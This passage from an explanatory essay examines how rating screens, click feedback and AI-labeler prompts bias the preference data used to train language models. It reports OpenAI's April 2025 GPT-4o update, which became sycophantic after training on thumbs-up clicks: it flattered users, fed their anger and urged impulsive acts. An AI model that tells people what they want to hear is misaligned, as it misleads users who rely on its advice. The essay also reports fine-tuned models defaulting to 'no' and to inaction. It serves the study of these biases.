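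Toxicity also depended on who supplied the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's by 0.035, slightly less than the gap between the five-point and two-point versions (0.044) and less than half the gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote (0.084). In this experiment, decisions a developer makes after collecting the ratings changed toxicity at least as much as the raters' gender did. The choice of algorithm had a larger effect than either. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a method that converts each rating into a numerical reward reduced it by 0.020.

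Higher ratings for emotional awareness don't necessarily produce a more emotionally aware model. Conservative participants gave higher ratings than liberals, and Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants, yet models trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings came out slightly less emotionally aware. If a group rates every answer higher by the same amount, the increase cancels when answers are compared, leaving only the group's preferences between them. However, GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

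### Thumbs up

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. Users aren't asked a specific question, so a thumbs-up could mean that the answer was correct, kind or simply welcome. The feedback comes only from users who choose to give it, usually before they know how the advice turned out.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

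OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In simplified form, the model's reward was a weighted sum:

$$r(y) = (1 - w)\, r_{\text{main}}(y) + w\, r_{\text{thumbs}}(y)$$

In the dementia case, suppose the main signal scores the gentle truth 0.3 higher, while the thumbs signal scores the kind lie 0.8 higher because many users who ask the question hope for permission to lie. The kind lie scores higher overall once the thumbs signal's weight $w$ passes 27%. Below that weight, the thumbs signal narrows the gap but the gentle truth still scores higher, so a developer who tests the signal at a low weight may see nothing alarming.

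This episode isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. It is also unclear how new the use of clicks was. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) had described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of teaching its models, and had blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had used the clicks as an additional reward, and thought including them at all was risky.

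OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release looked good, but none measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up clicks and on which of two answers users preferred, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the metrics look good.

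To discourage sycophancy, OpenAI then scored answers for it and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

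This is good evidence that a company can reduce a bias without redesigning the button, provided it has identified the bias and can measure it. In the notation used earlier, OpenAI found a feature $x$ that users' clicks favored and trained the model against it. The method doesn't help with a feature that nobody has thought to score, as was the case with sycophancy before April 2025. If OpenAI graded GPT-5 with the same kind of score it had trained on, the improvement may look larger than it would by another measure. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT's default models, including in the August 2026 update described in its *GPT-5.6* (2026), so these figures describe older models.

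User signals still had a role in GPT-5. According to the system card, a router decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI continuously trained it on signals that included how often users preferred a response and when they switched models. The router doesn't write the answers, but it could learn to send people to whichever model pleases them more.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers who objected. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them needed more time to move their work and that they preferred the older model. The company removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The restored version wasn't the April update, but it also had a reputation for pleasing people.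 A thumbs-up from these subscribers may have accurately reflected what they liked, and OpenAI had to decide whether it wanted the model to learn that preference.

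## Are AI labelers affected by the format of the question too?

A company that distrusts its users' clicks can have another model judge the answers, which is called AI feedback. A developer writes a prompt containing the dementia question, the two candidate answers and an instruction such as "choose the less harmful one". The model returns "A" or "B", and the software stores the same kind of record as it would for a rater's click. The prompt is the elicitation interface, with its own wording, answer options and order.

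Reiter and colleagues write that researchers increasingly use language models to generate labels. Sometimes the models replace human raters, as in UltraFeedback, and sometimes they propose labels that people then check.

### The same Reddit story, told differently

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how easily a model's moral verdict changes. They gave four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and asked who was at fault. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in 11 ways that were meant to preserve the conflict. The researchers also changed the instructions for a smaller set of posts.

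| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Trivial edit, such as a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| First-person rewrite without Reddit terms | 21.3% |
| Third-person rewrite about "the main person" | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message, where developers put standing rules | 22.5% |
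| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Some verdicts would have flipped even if nothing had been changed. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times, the models gave at least one different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model. The researchers therefore treat the effect of trivial edits as noise. That is doubtful for GPT-4.1, which flipped on 7.3% of the trivial edits but varied across its three runs of the original posts on only 3.9% of them.

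The two changes in point of view had a much larger effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's explanation is that models use the narrator's perspective as a clue about the social situation, whereas the weather has no bearing on who is to blame. People may do something similar, since they judged "you" and "Jim" differently in the dilemma about shooting a captive. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people's verdicts would have been steadier.

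But the prompts changed along with the story. The prompt for the original posts mentioned the Reddit forum and offered the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole". The prompts for the rewritten posts dropped the forum and used labels such as "At fault". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". So the 21% and 27% probably overestimate the effect of point of view.

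Persuasive lines sometimes backfired. In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions affect verdicts more than anything in the story does. Their comparison exaggerates the difference, because they tested the instructions on a smaller sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full set, 56% of verdicts blamed only the other person, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of doubtful cases, which any change would flip more often. Even so, moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11%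 of Claude's, although each figure comes from only 100 posts.

The 55% for the version without instructions is the least certain figure. The models wrote free-form advice, which a classifier then labeled by whom it blamed. The classifier agreed with one human annotator on only 48% of a validation sample and with the other on 56%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 68%. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether the advice blamed the narrator at all.

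Models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of verdicts when the prompt asked for a verdict first, but in 9% when they received only the story. A model acting as a judge may therefore condemn behavior that it would excuse if the person asked it for advice.

Asking models to reason at length before answering did little to make their verdicts more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of structured instructions 69% of the time with extended thinking and 68% without it.

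### Consistent answers that depend on the format

An AI labeler can give consistent answers when a prompt is repeated and still be sensitive to the format of the question. Reiter and colleagues showed this with the 3,000 tweets from the human experiment on five layouts. Seven models labeled each tweet for offensive language and hate speech: GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral models (Medium 3.5 and Large 3), Llama 4, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

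The twelve task designs varied the prompt in three ways. The prompt asked for the offensive language and hate speech labels separately, together in that order, or together in the reverse order. It contained one tweet or six, and it either did or didn't ask how confident the model was. The definitions stayed the same, and each model labeled every tweet three times under each design.

Reiter and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The median was 0.91 across repeated runs of the same design and 0.76 between different designs. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference, because the comparison between designs used each model's most common label from three runs. Agreement with the majority of human raters was lower, at 0.54.

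A formula that Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, fits to models' moral verdicts helps explain how a labeler can be so consistent and still depend on the format:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's own leaning on a case, from −1 to 1, and $m$ is how far the format pushes it. The sign depends on which version of the question the model gets. $s$ describes how gradually the model moves from rejecting to accepting as its leaning changes, so a small $s$ makes the model decisive.

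Suppose a model leans slightly toward accepting the kind lie ($\theta = 0.1$), the format shifts its judgment by $m = 0.3$ in either direction, and $s = 0.1$. The model then accepts the lie 98% of the time in one format and only 12% in the other. Repeating only the first prompt would make the model look almost perfectly consistent. If the model leaned strongly toward accepting the lie ($\theta = 0.8$), it would accept it more than 99% of the time in both formats. As with human raters, the format matters most in close cases.

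Depending on the design and model, AI labelers classified between 14.5% and 53.0% of the same tweets as hate speech. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 applied the label to 18.6% of tweets and GPT-4o-mini to 39.8%. For 3,000 tweets, a standard calculation would put the margin of error for the share of hate speech at 1.7 percentage points. Including the variation between runs, designs and models raises it to 17.7 points.

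Design effects also differed from model to model. Putting six tweets in one prompt raised the share of hate-speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. It cut the share of offensive-language labels by 5.9 points on average, but much of that came from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models, whose share fell by 20 points. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the average drop was about 3.5 points. GPT-5.4 was steadier, and no design choice moved its share of either label by more than about four points on average. It still labeled about 14% of tweets differently under at least one design.

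Across the six designs that didn't ask for confidence, the share of tweets labeled offensive varied 1.4 times as much as it had across the human layouts, and the share labeled hate speech varied 1.9 times as much. These ratios compare different sets of changes, since no human layout resembled a prompt with six tweets. People and models can also react to the same change in opposite ways, so a company can't learn how a model will respond to a question by pretesting it on people. For example, asking for both labels together lowered people's use of the offensive-language label by 6.0 points but raised the models' use of it by 2.7.

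Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence can't replace a test of several designs. Asking for it raised the share of offensive-language labels by 2.3 percentage points. But their results also suggest that low confidence can help a company find unstable labels, although it can't show which label is right. In 93% of comparisons between a tweet whose label changed across designs and one whose label didn't, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the first. For the other models, the figure ranged from 68% to 93%.

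### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Some format effects shift many models' answers in the same direction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in three studies, the first with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

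People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they allow by doing nothing. This omission bias was stronger in the models, which usually endorsed inaction. The bias also affected dilemmas about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that benefits many people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

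Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could depend on whether the question asked about doing something or not doing it. With dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this change in wording shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models favored "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. When the English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of the neutral letters A and B, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

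Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both. The version with no fine-tuning showed neither, nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The researchers conclude that the biases likely arise from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Centaur's results suggest that the kind of fine-tuning is the cause, since fine-tuning on human behavior didn't produce the biases in that model.

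This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but it covers only one family of models. Chatbot fine-tuning also combines several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show whether the biases came from raters' preferences, or whether the design of the rating screen contributed to them. If preference training is responsible, a company that uses a chatbot as a judge could pass the biases on to the next model it trains.

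Not all newer models lean toward "no". Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with different amounts of reasoning, and asked both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. On Huang's scale, 0 means that the two answers are consistent and −1 means that the model always answers "no" to both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning off. About three-quarters of that bias came from the word "no" and the rest from the order of the options. Turning reasoning on removed most of the bias.

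Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased, with a score of −0.08. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, scoring 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. An aversion to the word "yes" may have canceled out this tendency in the original format, or the tendency may appear only with neutral labels. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases of every kind, but neither newer nor larger models were consistently better.

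### Averaging over formats

Testing AI labelers for these effects is cheap. Reiter and colleagues paid about $12 to have GPT-5.4 label all 3,000 tweets three times, one tweet per prompt, and less than $1 to have GPT-4o-mini do the same. The human experiment needed 917 people to test five layouts. A company that uses AI feedback can therefore afford to ask every question in several formats and combine the answers.

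Suppose a model judging the kind lie answers "yes" to "Is this acceptable?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Is this unacceptable?" 60% of the time. Both answers mean that the lie is acceptable. Averaging the two rates, which gives 45%, largely cancels the model's bias toward "no". Averaging over both orders of two answers does the same for a bias toward whichever comes first.

Averaging can't cancel a bias toward the content of an answer. A judge that favors inaction will prefer an answer that tells the user to stay in the job over one that tells them to leave, whichever comes first. A reward model can learn that preference just as it could learn the effect of the honesty reminder. Human raters have biases too, but these may differ from person to person. When one model supplies every label, its bias affects all of them, and asking it 100 times mostly produces the same judgment.

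Using several models helps reduce bias when their biases differ. The four models that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested agreed with one another on only 63% to 77% of verdicts, depending on the pair, so combining their verdicts would probably cancel some of their individual biases. Combining verdicts would have done little to reduce the omission bias in the models that Cheung and colleagues tested, because those models were biased in the same direction.

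Huang's remedy is to drop the answer options. The model writes what it would do in its own words, and a second model, acting as judge, records which course of action it chose. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of these records and never assigned opposite choices. The decisions also matched the models' leanings on rating scales, with a median correlation of 0.87. The judges probably had an easier job than the classifier in the Reddit study, because Huang's models had to choose between two courses of action. Free text removes the effects of option order and of the words "yes" and "no", but a model can still favor inaction.

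None of these four studies trained a model on the labels it collected. The closest evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues, who trained two reward models on GPT-3.5's ratings and choices, but their experiment was about general quality rather than moral judgment. A company could check its AI labels against a sample of human ones, but it would first have to decide which format the humans should use.

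## When two interfaces disagree, which answer should a model learn?

Suppose a company collects judgments on the dementia case in two formats. Raters who score the answers separately favor the kind lie, while raters who choose between them favor the gentle truth. In the made-up example of how this could happen, the lie had 62% support in the first format and 27% in the second. The company can't tell from these percentages which result is biased, because a bias is a departure from a correct value and the percentages don't show what that value is. It can't find the correct value by removing the interface either, since any question needs wording, answer options and an order. It needs a standard from outside the data, and the right standard depends on why it is asking raters.

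### What are the raters for?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn facts or what a community believes. In the authority role, they represent the public, and their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

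Coyne doesn't discuss what to do when two formats produce different answers, but each role suggests a way to choose between the formats. The questions in the table are adapted from the paper's examples of wording that suits each role.

| Role | Question about the dementia case | Format to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer better fits company policy? | The one that matches the designers' own verdicts |
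| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, would the lie calm the father? | The one that gets more known answers right |
| Evidence about opinion | Would most people approve of the lie? | The one that better predicts the community's views |
| Authority | Should the assistant be able to recommend the lie? | The one the company committed to in advance |

In extension, the simplest approach, the designers judge a sample of cases themselves, keep the format in which raters agree with them more often, and overrule the raters where they still disagree. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this group because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing raters.

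If a company treats raters' judgments as evidence, it can compare two interfaces only where it has an independent standard to check the judgments against. Clinicians may know whether lying to people with dementia calms them, but nobody has such a standard for whether the lies are wrong. Community opinion is also hard to use as a check, because measuring it requires another interface.

If the raters have the authority to decide, the two formats are like two ballot designs that elect different candidates. The company has to choose a format before collecting judgments, for reasons the raters could accept. If it chooses after seeing the results, the designers have made the decision and the raters only appear to have. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch between how a company describes its process and how the process works "misattribution", and warns that it can make designers look less responsible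 for harm than they are.

Coyne thinks the evidence role is wrong for questions that reasonable people persistently disagree about and no independent standard settles. The dementia case seems to be one of these. If so, the company should either take responsibility for the verdict or hand the decision to a representative group. Coyne also recommends splitting a task into parts and collecting judgments on each in the way that suits it. Carers and clinicians could say how people with dementia react to such lies, and a different group could decide whether the assistant should recommend them. Coyne leaves open how to weigh the parts when they conflict.

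A further problem for the authority role is that, in a close case, whoever designs the ballot may determine the winner without interfering afterward. This weakens Coyne's argument that designers can set up the process and then keep their distance, as a government does with an independent agency. The representatives would have more real authority if they saw both results and helped choose the format.

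### Reflection, agreement and endorsement

A company could look for the judgment that best represents what each rater thinks, instead of starting from the raters' role. That might be the judgment a rater would reach after time, information and argument. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, discuss an ambitious version of this idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". Under this proposal, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Klingefjord and colleagues object that it is unclear how an AI would work this out, and that people couldn't inspect the result.

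Asking raters to think longer is more practical, but they start from whatever the interface has already brought to mind. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people to reflect on the trolley cases, the order of the cases affected their judgments as much as it did without reflection. Raters who reflect after scoring the answers separately could therefore settle on a different view from raters who reflect after comparing them.

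Another standard treats a judgment as reliable only if it stays the same when the interface changes. Ghafouri and colleagues include stability over time and across equivalent wordings among the signs of a genuine preference. But two interfaces can produce the same judgment because they share a flaw, such as the lack of a button for ties.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make a similar objection to relying on agreement between raters. They reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. One researcher's team was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and found it hard to agree on labels for single sentences. The team chose to label longer passages instead, which it expected to increase agreement. This made its measure of the stereotype less complete, because a remark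 about a woman wanting sex then counted once even if lawyers had repeated it several times, and the repetition could affect how people saw her.

Requiring agreement across formats also removes the cases that most need a decision. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the same people's ratings and comparisons matched on only 60% of pairs. A company that dropped the rest would have cleaner data but no guidance on many close questions.

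The company could instead let raters decide by showing them both of their answers and asking which one they stand by. However, this creates a third interface, on which some raters will keep whichever answer is easier to explain. Wu's participants readily defended answers they had never chosen. Other raters may say that both answers reflect what they think, which would suggest that they have no single ranking for the company to find.

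Agreement between interfaces is most useful for identifying cases where the format doesn't matter. In the remaining cases, the company can at least learn something about raters that it can't learn from their original clicks by asking which of their two answers they endorse. If raters are still split after seeing both of their answers, using a written policy with a named owner seems more honest than settling the question through the choice of interface.

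### Testing the screen before buying labels

Whichever standard a company adopts, it needs to know where its formats produce different answers. It can find out before the main collection begins by running a split-ballot trial of two or more versions of the screen.

The number of raters the company needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect. For a single case, it needs about 80 raters per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 38%. For the same chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40%, it needs about 385, and for a drop from 50% to 45%, about 1,560. Having each rater judge many cases reduces the cost of measuring the average shift, but the company learns less from 100 clicks by one person than from one click by each of 100 people. The company should also choose the important comparisons in advance, because some cases will show a significant difference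 by chance.

In slides on collecting labels, the survey researcher Stephanie Eckman (2025) recommends testing both the instructions and the instrument, and writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level. Testing can also reveal why raters disagree. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes: rater mistakes, incomplete instructions, cases with too little information, questions that depend on personal values, and raters from the wrong population. Several of these could apply to the dementia case. The instructions might not specify whose harm counts, and the prompt leaves out how upset the father gets when he hears the truth.

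More detailed instructions or a longer prompt could fix those two faults. Harvey and colleagues also list better instructions as a potential solution for questions that depend on values, but those instructions could amount to telling raters which value to prioritize. Treating every disagreement as a mistake would be worse. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers rejected many raters' work and refused to pay them, although unclear or impossible tasks were the more likely cause of the low agreement.

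### Repeating, rewording and recording

Once collection begins, the company can keep checking by hiding test items among the ordinary ones. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four kinds of check. Repeating an item tests whether a rater's answer is stable over time. Rewording it tests whether the phrasing affects the answer, and changing the order of presentation tests whether the order does. Asking about the same value through several items tests whether a rater takes a consistent position on it.

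Repeats and rewordings are most useful together. Suppose 200 raters judge the dementia case, see it again word for word a week later, and also judge a reworded version:

| Second version | Switched from A to B | Switched from B to A | Total switching | Net change in support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 12 | 12 | 12% | 0 points |
| New wording | 32 | 8 | 20% | −12 points |

Rewording increases switching by only eight percentage points, but it lowers support for answer A by 12 points. Switches under the same wording cancel out, while most switches under the new wording are away from answer A. A company that tracked only how often people contradicted themselves would underestimate the effect of rewording.

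Researchers rarely ask the same rater to judge an item twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported whether raters gave the same label both times. Many of those papers presumably collected no labels, so the rate among relevant papers must be higher. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues seemed never to have heard of the practice. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait between the two judgments, and raters may remember their first answer if the gap is short.

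How to handle an inconsistent answer is less clear. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the question when people construct their preferences, and fixing the instrument when it causes errors. But participants in the kidney study took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so a company that excluded inconsistent raters might lose some who were thinking hard about a close case.

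Consistency checks also miss raters who reliably answer a different question from the one the company meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person could take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters could pass every consistency check. To find out how raters understood the word, the company would have to interview them or compare how different groups respond to related items.

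Randomizing the order of cases also lets the company measure the order effect by comparing the answers of raters who saw the dementia case first with those of raters who saw it later. In batches of 20, only about one rater in 20 sees the dementia case first, so this comparison needs a large sample.

If the screen has buttons for "equal" and "don't know", the company should also report how often raters use them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers an example, although it studies language models rather than people. It adds "Equal" and "Depends" to a set of two-option moral dilemmas, leaves those answers out of its preference rankings, and separately reports how often they were chosen. Without that rate, a ranking based only on decided answers could hide the fact that most respondents took no side.

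This helps later users of the data only if they know what the screen looked like. In a talk, Eckman (2024) recommends publishing screenshots of the instrument, the order of the items, the training materials and the raters' characteristics. A company that tests several screens should also record which one each rater saw, because it can't estimate the effect of the screen afterward without that record.

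### Fitting several formats at once

With that record, a company can train one reward model on labels from every format and include a term for the interface. Let $f$ be the format:

$$P(A \succ B \mid f) = \sigma\big(u_A - u_B + b_f(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

As with the honesty reminder, $x$ marks answers that recommend a falsehood, and $b_f$ measures how strongly format $f$ pushes raters toward those answers. After training, the developer would drop $b_f$ and score answers by $u$ alone.

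In the dementia example, the expression inside the parentheses is 0.5 for ratings and −1.0 for choices. The data therefore show that the two values of $b_f$ differ by 1.5. They can't show what $u_A - u_B$ is, because adding 1 to both values of $b_f$ and subtracting 1 from $u_A - u_B$ would predict exactly the same clicks. The developer has to add an assumption, and the winner depends on it:

| Assumption | $u_A - u_B$ | Implied support for the kind lie |
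|---|---|---|
| Ratings have no bias | 0.5 | 62% |
| Choices have no bias | −1.0 | 27% |
| The two biases are equal and opposite | −0.25 | 44% |

The last assumption depends on which formats the company happened to include, even though it sounds neutral. If a third format gave 0.9, the average of the three would be about 0.13 and the lie would win with 53%. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the problem comes from having no standard for choosing between the formats.

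The interface term is still useful for finding the verdicts that depend on the format. Once the developer has estimated the difference of 1.5 from many cases, it can apply that estimate to any pair in which only one answer recommends a falsehood. If the average of the pair's gaps in the two formats is more than 0.75 in either direction, the same answer wins in both. The developer could train on those pairs and send the others to the people who write its policy.

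No published reward model seems to include such a term for human moral labels. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) comes close by combining reward models learned from six kinds of feedback. However, it uses simulated feedback, so it can't show how people's moral answers change with the format.

### Asking people to explain what they value

If clicks leave so much unclear, a company could ask people what they care about. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes, then used the transcript to predict their answers to new cases. The moral topic was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented cases for people to judge. Another group wrote a paragraph about their views.

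On the bread question, GPT-4 made better predictions with the transcripts than with no information about the person. The transcripts had no statistically significant advantage over the paragraphs, though each method had only 20–30 participants per topic. People generally found being questioned no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the questioning had changed people's views by comparing the test answers of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written paragraphs. They saw no shift, but the groups were small enough that they could have missed a modest one. GPT-4 also wasn't being used to persuade anyone, unlike the chatbots that changed people's moral ratings in Hong Kong.

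People's explanations can also conflict with their judgments. In a task about which email addresses a website should accept, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A person might write that an assistant should never recommend lying and still approve of the kind lie. The company would again have two answers from the same person and no rule for choosing between them.

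A newer method lets people correct what a model has inferred from their choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and fitted a preference model to each person's answers. The system then showed some participants its three main inferences in plain language and let them affirm or remove each one. This applies the endorsement standard to general reasons as well as single verdicts. But people may accept any flattering description of their values, which a company could test by mixing in a few false descriptions.

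*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) uses a language model to infer people's attitudes to privacy from how they play a role-playing game. The researchers compared its predictions with the answers players gave to ten yes-or-no questions a few days later. This is a reasonable first test, but it measures the richer format against the simpler one, so anything the game revealed that yes-or-no questions miss would count as an error.

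### Building a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues propose a method that also compares people's values with one another. They tested it on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants picked one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do.

GPT-4 then asked participants what they would pay attention to when answering, and turned their replies into a "values card" that they could edit. The cards are more specific than a word like "honesty". One person who values honesty may pay attention to how strong the evidence is, while another looks for words that the listener could misunderstand. The cards could reveal the differences in interpretation that consistency checks miss.

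Next, each participant read three short stories by GPT-4 in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. They then used PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages, to find the values the arrows led to. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the votes for A also count indirectly toward D.

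The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. After seeing one neighboring value that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, the same share thought their own value's position was fair.

The researchers also tested whether the graph ranks values higher when people with relevant experience hold them. Among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one topic.

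In the dementia case, the method might find a value that most people consider wiser than either "spare him pain" or "tell him the truth", such as joining him in his memories without adding false ones. It could therefore resolve some disagreements that would only be recorded if people were asked to choose between two answers.

But the stories are a strong influence. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may answer "yes" partly because the story is well told. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A split-ballot test would also help here. Half of the participants could read a story in which someone moves from A to B, and the other half an equally persuasive one in which someone moves from B to A. If majorities approved of both moves, the direction of the arrow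 would depend only on which story GPT-4 had written.

Participants' satisfaction doesn't resolve this concern, because people can feel well represented by a value that the chatbot helped them phrase. Klingefjord and colleagues also didn't train a model on the graph. One of their proposals is to have people or an AI rate how well each answer follows the winning value, which would raise the usual questions about rating screens again.

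Deliberation has similar strengths and weaknesses. A carer can tell other participants things about dementia that they couldn't convey by pressing a button. Klingefjord and colleagues borrow from deliberation by having people read the reasoning behind a change of value before they vote, and 70% of their participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But someone has to choose the participants, the briefing materials and the moderator. The researchers point out that having preselected experts write the briefing makes it harder for new expertise to emerge. A company could give separate groups different briefings on the same case and record everyone's private verdict before and after. If the groups' verdicts diverged, their considered judgments would depend on the briefing.

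### When an algorithm picks the questions

Rich interviews take time, so some researchers try to get more from each simple comparison. In active learning, an algorithm uses a person's earlier answers to pick the next question that is likely to be most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two such algorithms with randomly chosen questions. It tested them on simulated people, whose true preferences were known, using up to 50 comparisons per person.

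Active learning did better than random questions as long as a simulated person kept the same simple priorities. When the priorities changed partway through, the better of the two active learning algorithms often recovered quickly if the options had five features. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both algorithms often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had relied on answers that no longer applied.

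The better algorithm kept its advantage when people had fixed priorities but sometimes made mistakes on close calls. The advantage mostly disappeared when their priorities varied from one question to the next, and it shrank or vanished when people used if-then rules but the algorithm assumed a weighted sum. In the kidney surveys and interviews, real people showed signs of both varying priorities and if-then rules.

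Interface effects are another reason to be cautious about active learning. One of the algorithms picks the comparisons whose answers are hardest to predict, and the interface has the most influence on these. A push of −0.9, like that of the honesty reminder, cuts support for an answer from 50% to 29% in an evenly divided case, but only from 95% to about 89% in a clear one. A dataset full of closely divided cases would therefore be more affected by the interface than a random sample. A company that uses active learning should at least keep some randomly chosen questions for testing.

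### Is the checking worth the money?

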